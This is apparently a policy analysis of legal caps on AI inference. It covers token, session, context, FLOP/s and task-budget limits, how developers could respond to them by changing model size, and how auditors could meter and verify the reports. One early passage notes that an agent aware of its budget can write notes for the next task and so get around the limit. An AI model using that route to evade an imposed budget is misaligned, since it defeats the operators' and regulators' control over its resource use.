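Operators already have several ways to limit the resources a task uses. McFadyen and colleagues set the reasoning effort of the OpenAI and Anthropic models and limited them to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They also limited the total tokens in each run and stopped any call after 90 minutes. Other testers limit the number of steps or the money spent. These controls are meant to keep tests affordable and comparable.

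A limit on each call is a weak substitute for a task budget because it resets with the next call. A thousand calls with 16,000 reasoning tokens each can use 16 million. In the experiments, the researchers set the limit on the whole run in their own software and could change it at any time. A legal ceiling would have to remain in force even when the customer wanted to continue. If the provider had to enforce it, the provider would need to know which calls belonged to the same task, including any that the customer sent to a competitor or ran on its own machines.

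Regulators would also have to decide what information the agent should have about its budget. The agents in the Erdős tests could use a tool to check how much time and how many tokens they had left. Because of the pricing mistake, the tool showed about $160 of spending when Astra had spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that Astra paced its work by the wrong figure and might have behaved differently with an accurate one.

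An agent that can see how much of its budget is left can finish a smaller part of the job or leave its files in order. It can also write thorough notes for the next task, which makes the budget easier to get around. If the limit comes without warning, the agent may stop halfway through a change to a customer's database. A budget for agents that work on live systems would therefore need to include a small reserve that the agent could use only to complete or undo its last action.

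## How does each limit respond when a developer changes model size?

An operator who reaches one of these limits can also switch to a different model. A token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, so a model with ten times as many active parameters uses about ten times as much arithmetic per token. Under a FLOP limit, the larger model could process only about a tenth as many tokens, which would push developers toward smaller models, whereas a token limit would push them toward larger ones because it allows the same number of tokens at any model size.

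### Larger models under caps on tokens, sessions and context

Suppose a rule allows 1,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, and ignoring input and attention, a provider at this limit computes at

2 × 10^11 × 1,000 × 50 = 10^16 FLOP/s

If the provider switches to a model with 1 trillion active parameters, the figure rises to 10^17 FLOP/s. The provider still complies because it runs the same 1,000 streams and writes the same 50,000 tokens per second.

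A cap on the speed of each stream also removes one of the main reasons to choose a small model, its speed. Under a cap of 50 tokens per second, customers would get the same speed from a small model as from a large one, and would have more reason to pay for the better model.

A cap on the number of sessions alone does not restrict model speed or size. An operator with hard problems would run the largest available model in each session, while one who needs a lot of simple text might prefer a small, fast model.

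A cap on context length frees resources that an operator can use for a larger model. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000, depending on the model. Limiting the cache in bytes would discourage large models only slightly. According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 53 times the parameters of a 0.6-billion-parameter one but needs only 2.3 times the cache for 32,000 tokens (8 GB compared with 3.5 GB).

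Training a model from scratch takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and one with 1 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^26. The smaller model falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the larger one exceeds both that and California's threshold of 10^26, so existing laws would cover the larger model. But a provider that already has both models can switch between them without further training by loading the other one.

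### Smaller models under a cap on FLOP/s

Now suppose the limit is 10^16 FLOP/s. A model with 100 billion active parameters can generate 50,000 tokens per second under it. A model with 10 billion needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so it can generate 500,000. If the smaller model is good enough for the job, the provider could serve ten times as many users, make ten attempts at each problem or send ten times as many fraudulent letters.

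Developers could prepare for such a cap by training small models for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best model size when training and inference both have fixed budgets. If each attempt by a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP per token, a budget of C allows k = C ÷ 2N attempts. The compute for one attempt with a 70-billion-parameter model is therefore enough for ten with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's formulas favour much smaller models, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. However, the researchers tested only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters on simple tasks, and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct.

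A training-compute threshold would not detect a change in model size if the developer changed the number of training tokens in inverse proportion. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion.

A cap on FLOP/s can also lead operators to choose smaller models than their hardware costs justify. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only FLOP, making many attempts with a small model looked best. When they also counted the time chips spend reading memory, it was better to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before adding attempts or lengthening the reasoning. Doing so reduced the resources needed for the same accuracy by up to a factor of three.

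Their result applies to long reasoning, where reading the cache takes most of the time. For short programs, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) found in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* that eight parallel attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model took less time than one by a 32-billion-parameter model, even though they used about 1.75 times the FLOP. The chip could read the small model's parameters once for all eight attempts. A FLOP/s cap would discourage the use of the small model here, even though it was faster.

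The effect of a task budget depends on its unit. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a developer can increase compute from 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP by moving from 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters. With a budget of 2 × 10^18 FLOP, moving from 100 billion to 10 billion active parameters raises the number of tokens allowed from 10 million to 100 million. A budget in money favours whichever model costs least per success at current prices, and a budget in elapsed time favours fast models running on many chips.

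### How much capability extra inference recovers

A small model is useful under a FLOP/s cap only if its extra tokens can make up for its lower ability. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, compared a Google model with one about 14 times larger on high-school competition mathematics. The smaller model could use extra computation to revise its answers or to search among solutions using a second model that scored each step.

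The researchers matched the total FLOP of the two models, including training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens written in use divided by the number used in training, then the smaller model can use

M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

times as much inference compute per token of the larger model's output. With M = 14, this is about 258 times when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22. A cap on inference gives no credit for cheaper training, so it would allow 14 times, close to the case with R = 22. In that case, extra inference still beat the larger model on easy questions but lost to it on harder ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little at any ratio.

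Newer results favour small models more when a program can check the answers. Galanti and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts and a 32-billion-parameter model one. The smaller model scored 77.8 per cent on one coding benchmark, against 77.9 per cent for the larger, and won on three others by 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points. At equal FLOP, the smaller model would get only four or five attempts, so its narrowest wins might become losses.

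The researchers chose among the attempts using tests supplied with the benchmarks. When a compressed version of the small model had to write its own tests, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the large one with eight attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, 57 per cent of the tasks still had no correct answer after 500 attempts.

Small models fall further behind large ones on long jobs. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from the GLM-4.7 family, with 30 billion and 355 billion total parameters, on 500 real software bugs, with one attempt per bug for each model.

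| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | 30-billion model | 355-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 2% | 36% |

The last group had only 45 bugs, so the small model fixed just one. More attempts might have helped, but a model that almost never succeeds would need very many.

Operators can also combine the two sizes. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave every bug to the small model first and started again with the large one if it failed. This used 16.4 per cent fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone, with no loss of accuracy, but doubled the average time per task from 42 to 85 minutes. An operator under a compute cap could use the same method to save the large model for hard tasks. However, the simulation used the benchmark's tests to detect when the small model failed, and many real tasks have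 no such tests.

For models that answer questions about images, the benefit of extra inference varies with the type of question. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model with extra inference could sometimes beat a model eight times larger. On a test that depended mainly on perception, extra inference made results worse.

Extra inference is also a poor substitute for knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer, because they attempted questions they had declined before. Reasoning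 cannot supply an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if nothing in the question or the model determines it. An operator could instead let a small model use a search engine, and a FLOP/s cap would barely restrict its searches.

### Total and active parameters

Many leading models are *mixtures of experts*. Parts of each layer consist of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. If it selects one in every s experts, then

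active parameters = shared parameters + expert parameters ÷ s

A model with 40 billion shared parameters and 960 billion in experts has 1 trillion in total. If s is 16, each token uses 60 billion of the expert parameters plus the 40 billion shared ones, so 100 billion are active. The developer could double the number of experts while the model still uses the same number per token. The total would rise to 1.96 trillion, but the active parameters would stay at 100 billion. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that extra experts add negligible computation but require more memory. A cap on FLOP/s therefore gives developers a reason to make models sparser as well as smaller.

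Total and active parameter counts matter for different abilities. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models that varied in both counts. Memorisation improved with total parameters, while reasoning depended more on active compute and on the amount of training data per parameter. A developer under a FLOP/s cap could therefore add experts to store more facts, and improve reasoning by running extra attempts on problems whose answers a program can check.

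Active parameters are also a poor guide to hardware needs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a sparse Qwen3 model, with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active, to a dense one with 4 billion parameters, all active. The two scored almost the same on a sample of school mathematics problems. By the 2N rule, the sparse model needs a quarter less arithmetic per token, but it used about 70 GB of memory, compared with 17 GB for the dense model, and generated 4,618 tokens per second, compared with 12,767. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

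By Erdil's formula, a batch of b streams uses an average share of 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts. With s = 16, that is about 6 per cent for one stream and 98 per cent for a batch of 64. A law that referred to "model size" would have to state whether it meant total or active parameters. A limit on total parameters would treat the trillion-parameter model above the same as a trillion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token, although the model above does a tenth of the arithmetic.

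### Moving capability into a smaller model

*Distillation* trains a model to reproduce the outputs of a system that uses more computation. The retraining that Osogami describes is one form. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose neural network learned to predict the results of its own searches. Developers can also train a small language model on a large one's answers.

Suppose a model with 1 trillion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on them takes another 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The small model uses almost 2 × 10^12 fewer FLOP per token than the large one, so the savings match the compute used for distillation after roughly 10 billion tokens, or less than six hours at 500,000 tokens per second. Under a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s, the large model would need 23 days to write the solutions, but the operator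 would have to do this only once.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) points out that a model needs enough parameters to store the facts it knows, so distillation cannot fit unlimited knowledge into a small one. Distillation is better suited to transferring a narrow skill, such as writing persuasive emails, than a large model's full range of abilities.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

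Better training methods also let small models do more. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 8 to 216.

Those estimates mainly concern training, so they do not apply directly to a cap on inference. If developers increase parameters and training data in proportion, model size grows with the square root of training compute. The FLOP per token needed for a given level of performance would then fall by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4 each year. After three years, a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would allow work that now takes 2.8 × 10^16 to 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it by 29 to 59 per cent every year. The cuts might have to be even larger if developers also distil models or train small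 ones for longer.

Some improvements do not change the FLOP per token. *MoRE* (2026) describes a new design for mixture-of-experts layers that memorised more names and numbers from a synthetic phone book than standard layers with the same active FLOP.

The software-repair results show how much models can improve without exceeding a fixed size. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best models with fewer than 40 billion total parameters fixed almost none of the 500 bugs in mid-2024 and 61.2 per cent of them by early 2026, using the same agent software. Some of the rise may come from training on similar problems, since the benchmark is public. Even so, a regulator who exempted models of this size in 2024 because they could hardly repair software would have had to reconsider within two years.

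A fixed token cap can become a weaker limit even faster, because developers can use larger models as well as better methods. The cap also doesn't directly show that the model has changed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* offers a partial check for models of undisclosed size. It uses about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity to estimate a model's factual knowledge, and from that a rough minimum for its parameter count. The estimate can be too low if the model refuses to answer, and it reflects total parameters more than active ones. A provider's own records would give clearer evidence.

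| Limit | Direction of the push | Cost of switching | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | Larger models | More FLOP and memory per token | FLOP/s rises while the token rate stays the same |
| Simultaneous sessions | Larger models for hard problems, small fast ones for simple text | More FLOP per token, or lower ability | FLOP/s or tokens per session change |
| Context length | Larger models | More FLOP per token, and summarising | Parameters take up more memory and caches take up less |
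| FLOP/s | Smaller or sparser models | Lower ability on hard tasks, or more memory for experts | The token rate rises while FLOP/s stays the same, or memory use rises |
| Task budget in tokens | Larger models | More FLOP per task | FLOP per task rises |
| Task budget in FLOP | Smaller or sparser models | More attempts, and a way to check them | Tokens or attempts per task rise |
| Task budget in money | The lowest cost per success | Depends on current prices | Bills list a different model |
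| Task budget in time | Faster models | More chips, or lower ability | The token rate or number of chips rises |

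## Which of these quantities can an outsider measure and verify?

The provider of a reasoning model counts the tokens the model writes and charges the customer for them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows one request whose bill included 2,624 reasoning tokens. Most large providers hide the reasoning and show the customer a summary at most, so the customer can't count the tokens independently and has to trust the provider's count.

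A legal limit would need a meter, an honest report of what it records and some way for a third party to catch a false report. Providers already meter most of the quantities discussed so far, but verifying their reports is much harder. How much verification is needed depends on who is relying on the reports. A national regulator that can search a company's offices and prosecute its managers for lying might accept the company's own records, but a rival government in a treaty probably would not.

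### Where a meter can sit

A meter on a chip can record arithmetic, memory use and power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things inspectors could examine. But tokens, users and tasks exist only in the software. For example, a chip that has performed 2 × 10^16 FLOP may have processed 100,000 tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters or a million tokens with one of 10 billion.

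The server software that groups streams into batches must track every stream, each token in it and the size of its cache, so it is the best place to measure the output token rate, the number of streams and the context length. But the software belongs to the provider, and outsiders do not normally have access to it.

The provider's interface records the account, the time and the number of input and output tokens for each customer request. It doesn't record what the same customer sends to a competitor, and the provider's own agents might not use it at all.

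An agent platform is the software that starts agents and gives them tools. It can record which agent started which, even when the agents use models from different companies, so it is well placed to count sessions and tasks. But it depends on model providers for token counts, and many customers run the platform themselves. A task budget would therefore need the platform's records to show which calls belong together and the provider's records to show how much computation each call used.

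### Rate limits already in force

Commercial providers already count and restrict use in real time. Ansari collected their published limits in May 2026. Anthropic's per-minute limits ranged from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens on its lowest tier to 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens on its highest numbered tier. OpenAI limited both requests and tokens per minute and per day, and customers qualified for higher tiers once they had paid set amounts, from $5 to $1,000. Google allowed 1,000 requests per minute to the isolated environments in which its customers' agents run code. A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error message and has to try again later.

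These limits apply to an account over a minute or a day, and none of those above restricts the speed of a single stream. They restrict concurrency only indirectly, through the relation

average requests in progress = requests started per minute × average minutes per request

A customer limited to 4,000 requests per minute can have 2,000 in progress at once if each takes 30 seconds, or 40,000 if each takes ten minutes and the token limits allow it. A regulator who wanted to limit simultaneous sessions would therefore have to ask providers for a new limit, although providers already have the information to enforce one.

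### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rated twenty possible ways of governing inference on a four-level scale of readiness, based on academic papers, documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a lighter survey of Amazon's cloud service. Fifteen reached the highest level, "currently deployable", which requires only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A token count can therefore qualify even if nobody outside the company can confirm it.

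He then rated each mechanism against adversaries of low, medium and high capability in four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, its user and someone who modifies it. The hardest case is a state that runs its own AI systems.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a state running its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
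| Counts of reasoning tokens and cached text | Currently deployable | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Currently deployable | Partial |
| Inference on attested hardware | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | Partial |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Needs research (5 to 10 years) | Inadequate |
| Power monitoring for each request | Speculative | Inadequate |

None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against such a state, and seventeen were inadequate. Most of them rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the platform. They do much better against customers. Thirteen were adequate against users with few resources, though only three against the most capable.

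The partial rating for rate limits seems too high. Ansari argues that even a state with its own machines would have to use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That may be true of a state that rents most of its capacity, but not of one that owns enough chips.

The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one level stricter on the other two. The agreement score (Cohen's kappa) is 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample. The check did not cover the ratings against adversaries, although the conclusion about states follows easily enough, since a state can ignore a meter it controls.

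### Auditing token counts

Researchers have mostly studied false token counts as a billing problem. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) observe in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* that charging by the token gives providers a financial reason to misreport. Their auditor sends a series of queries and tracks a martingale, a running score that should not rise on average if the provider is honest, so a large rise is evidence of misreporting.

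Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes checking whether the reported token count falls within a reasonable range, given the question and the final answer. The range would have to be wide, because models of similar ability can differ almost threefold in how much they write per task, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 do. A range check could catch a grossly false count but could not show whether a provider was 10 per cent over a legal limit.

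*CoIn* (2025) uses a hash tree, a structure in which a single short code fixes a long list of entries. The provider enters a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token, and a trusted auditor can then check the count without reading all the reasoning. To detect filler, a separate check measures how relevant the hidden text is to the question and answer. In the best case, the system detected inflated counts 94.7 per cent of the time. *Token Inflation* (2026) later concluded that no amount of transparency guarantees an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence.

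These audits address a provider's incentive to report too many tokens, but under a legal cap, a provider near its limit would want to report too few. A hash tree is less useful here because it can reveal changes to recorded entries but cannot show that some are missing. Regulators could instead use billing records as the legal count, so that a provider that understated its tokens would have to charge its customers less. This would not work for flat-rate subscriptions or the provider's internal agents, which are not billed per token.

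### Recomputing a sample of outputs

An auditor could also rerun a recorded request on the same model and compare the tokens. If they match, including the hidden ones, the count for that request is correct.

Small rounding differences complicate the comparison. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the other requests in the batch. Auditors therefore often accept approximate matches, which leaves room for a dishonest operator to cheat. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that two widely used inference programs produce exactly the same result whenever the work is arranged in the same way. An auditor with the right information can therefore demand an exact match without slowing down the server.

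Exact matching might also help to count sessions. Cankaya mentions unreported requests in a batch as one kind of hidden computation. The mix of requests in a batch can affect the last digits of a result, so an auditor who reproduces the batch from the provider's records may find a mismatch if the records omit a request.

The auditor would need to recompute only a small share of the records, because each random check raises the chance of finding a false one. If one record in a hundred is false, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. For a provider with a million requests a day, 300 is 0.03 per cent of the daily total. If one record in a thousand is false, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The provider must preserve all the records before the auditor chooses which to check, and must not know the choice in advance.

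Recomputation also can confirm only what the model wrote, without showing when. An inspector can measure the speed of a public service by posing as a customer and timing the output, as companies that compare AI models do. The inspector could also test the context limit by sending longer and longer texts. Neither test would reveal how fast the provider's internal agents run or how much text they can use.

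An auditor also can't recompute work that the provider never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) therefore aims to let a cluster's operator prove that no undeclared work ran on it, using evidence that the operator can't alter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines devices that tap the cluster's network with recomputation and physical monitoring, so that two hostile parties could use the system without trusting any of its digital parts. An online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that knowing totals such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips doing inference isn't enough to stop covert development, and that the system must capture evidence of individual jobs.

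These systems could in principle supply the records needed for limits on tokens, context or sessions, but inspectors would have to install equipment in the data centres of companies or countries that want to keep their work secret.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some chips can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the software inside. If regulators approved an inference program with a built-in token counter, the chip's signed statement could show that the provider was running that program and had not changed the counter. With a trusted clock, the program could also report tokens per second.

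*IMMACULATE* (2026) puts the overhead of this protection at about 20 per cent on an H100, so a provider might need a fifth to a quarter more chips for the same output. Nvidia supports the feature on its H100 and B200 chips, and Google's cloud sells machines with similar protection. Ansari found that no major provider offered it through the interface customers use to reach its models, but he expects that they could within two or three years. The signature would cover only the chips that use the feature, so the provider could still run other work on other chips.

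A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

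Generating proofs takes far more computation. A GPU generating proofs processes about one seventy-second as many tokens as it would in normal service, or about one ninety-fourth at the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would therefore take more than 70 times as many chips as serving them. If auditors asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, the extra work would be about 7 per cent. That makes spot checks plausible sooner than the five to ten years Ansari estimates, though his main objection, the amount of computation needed to prove everything, still stands.

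The prototype itself also needs to be audited, because Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. A proof that a model wrote a reply also does not show how many other streams the model was writing at the time.

### Meters on chips and power lines

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is an attractive target for regulation partly because it is easy to measure, report and verify. Their suggestions included a registry of AI chips and physical limits on the connections between them. These measures suit a cap on the FLOP/s a cluster can perform, because an inspector can count the chips and multiply by their rated speed. Measuring how many operations the chips actually perform requires a meter.

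Aguirre would build limits into the chips, much as phone makers build security features into phones. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. Of the units he suggests for metered licences to run inference, time is the simplest, since a chip can count it without information about the model. Counting FLOP requires a counter that the operator can't alter. To count tokens, the chip would also have to detect when the software had produced one, so the regulator would have to trust the software as well.

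If a chip enforced Aguirre's speed limit by slowing its arithmetic, a heavily loaded server would produce less text, but a single stream might hardly slow down, because its speed usually depends on memory. To slow a single stream, the chip would have to slow its memory too, or run approved software that released tokens at a fixed rate.

Inspectors can also measure a chip from the outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a sensor that records the current flowing into a GPU and compares it with a reference recording of the work the operator has declared. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short periods in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need an easy way to rule most of them out. If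 someone corrupts the reference recording, the method fails without warning.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method in which an inspector gives the chip computations to perform and measures how long they take. A delay suggests that the chip is busy with something else, and a memory test shows whether data is on the chip or somewhere slower. The method needs no trusted software or counters from the manufacturer. It provides statistical signs of activity, which could help verify a cap on FLOP/s but would not show whether a server was generating text for one user at 1,000 tokens per second or for 20 users at 50 tokens per second each.

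### A log of GPU-hours and tokens

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed recent plan for company records. AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, so that the public could verify a promise to slow research down.

A database would record each job's GPU-hours, the type of GPU and when the job ran. For inference, it would also record the user's key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output went into training. It would include a transcript unless the customer had a no-data-retention agreement. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, classify each job and publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the totals. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company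 had classified as not advancing AI capabilities.

Dean and Larsen designed the log for a different purpose, but an auditor could use it to check several of the limits discussed here. Dividing tokens by time gives a rate, entries with overlapping times show how much was running at once, and transcripts would show the context length. The log would also record which agents a research job started and which agent started the job. The auditor could follow these links to add up the compute behind a project, although someone would still have to decide where one task ended.

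Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to exploit its gaps. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but the scheme is still a proposal. In the blog version, they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of 6 per cent might be acceptable for a rule about a company's overall use of compute. If research may take up 20 per cent of the total and the company reports 15, it is probably still within the limit. But on a cluster at Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, 6 per cent of the compute could run 600,000 streams of the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, each at 50 tokens per second. With an error that large, such a log alone could not verify a cap of 1,000 sessions.

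Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators need a full account of compute before they can enforce narrower rules, because a company can get around nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. The same applies to a limit on tokens or context length, which is a reason to start with the log anyway.

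Such a log would also hold a lot of private information. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would permit it. Regulators could limit the exposure by routinely collecting only counts and times, and opening transcripts only for sampled or suspicious entries. Customers whose data the company doesn't keep would remain hard to audit.

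### Use through other people's accounts

A provider's records identify accounts, not the people who control them. In several cases investigated by the security firm Mandiant, criminals used stolen credentials in 2026 to run AI models at other companies' expense. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that some victims' bills reached $1 million. One attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and supplied the access to a service that resold it.

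The attacker averaged over 1,000 calls per minute. Anthropic's highest published tier allowed 4,000 requests per minute, so a limit of that size would not have stopped the attacker. The provider could have counted every call correctly and still attributed them all to the victim. The legal record of who used the tokens would then be wrong until a jump in spending exposed the theft.

Providers have some ways to connect accounts to people. Ansari notes that Anthropic collects identity documents in certain circumstances and that OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google's standard period is 90 days. A task budget that added up related work over 90 days would need records from the whole period.

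Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud companies could probably detect developers who split up their computing jobs to avoid regulation. Splitting may be harder to detect with inference. Large training jobs usually belong to a few identifiable customers, as Ansari points out, whereas inference arrives as vast numbers of small requests, often sent by software. And if someone used several providers, those providers would have to share their records to see that the requests came from one operator.

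### Models on private hardware

When people run a model with public parameters on their own machines, no provider keeps records of its use. Ansari finds that no system exists for monitoring such use collectively, and that regulators would have to fall back on controlling the hardware. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said at a September 2026 panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

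Nobody has a reliable count of these private copies, but Xiaomi's public model can write over 1,000 tokens per second on only eight GPUs. Aguirre's plan would require operators to report at 10^18 FLOP/s, and eight H100s would provide less than a hundredth of that. A private operator could therefore exceed a strict limit on token rate, context length or compute per task on equipment that inspectors are unlikely to visit.

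Running a million streams, by contrast, takes thousands of chips. Those chips need a large building and a lot of power, and their manufacturers have records of the sales. Physical inspection therefore works best for limits on total computation and, less directly, on very large numbers of sessions. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. A rule with that exemption could still bind the large providers, which run the most capable models, but it would not limit everyone's speed.

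| Quantity | Meter | Who holds it | How an outsider could check it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Chip counters, and power or current sensors | Data-centre operator, or an inspector | Count the chips to find capacity; use sensors or attested counters to find actual use | Capacity is easier to check than use, and small sites escape notice |
| Output token rate | Server software with a clock | Provider | Time the public service as a customer; use an attested counter and clock | Hidden reasoning, internal agents, private copies and differences between tokenizers |
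| Simultaneous sessions | Server software and agent platform | Provider, and often the customer | Compare the times in the logs; recompute sampled batches | Linked accounts, use of several providers and disputes over what counts as a session |
| Context length | Server software | Provider | Send long test requests; recompute sampled requests from the recorded input | Internal agents, private copies and text stored outside the context |
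| Task budget | Agent platform for grouping calls, server software for the amount used | Customer and provider | Follow the logged links between agents and jobs, then check sampled counts | Disputes over what counts as a task, use of several providers and reuse of earlier results |

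## What happened when chip export rules limited some measures of speed and not others?

US export rules on AI chips are the closest precedent for limits on token rate, sessions or context length. Since 2022, these rules have restricted sales to China by setting numerical limits on a few measures of speed. Nvidia, the main supplier, repeatedly designed new chips that fell just inside the limits, and the government then changed what it measured.

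### October 2022: arithmetic and links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the original limits. The bureau, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions at once, and it would normally refuse the licence. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic:

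score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The bureau used the manufacturer's highest advertised speed, with every processing unit working at once, so nobody had to measure how heavily a buyer used the chip.

Interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, matters most when developers spread a job over many chips, as they do to train a large model. The rule's definition of it expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its memory, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which usually determines how fast a chip can generate a single stream of text.

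A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by making chips that failed to meet one. Its A100 scored 4,992 and had an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB per second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had its interconnect bandwidth reduced to 400 GB per second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with the bandwidth cut from 900 GB per second to 400. A model that fitted on one chip could generate text just as fast on these versions as on the originals.

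### October 2023: total performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security later learned that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, 13 months after the original. It dropped the interconnect condition, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The score was now called total processing performance (TPP), and a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that threshold.

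The bureau also expected buyers to replace one large chip with several small ones, so it added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a manufacturer divided an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,600 but still have a density of 6. Mondaq reports that a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence, so all three would still be covered.

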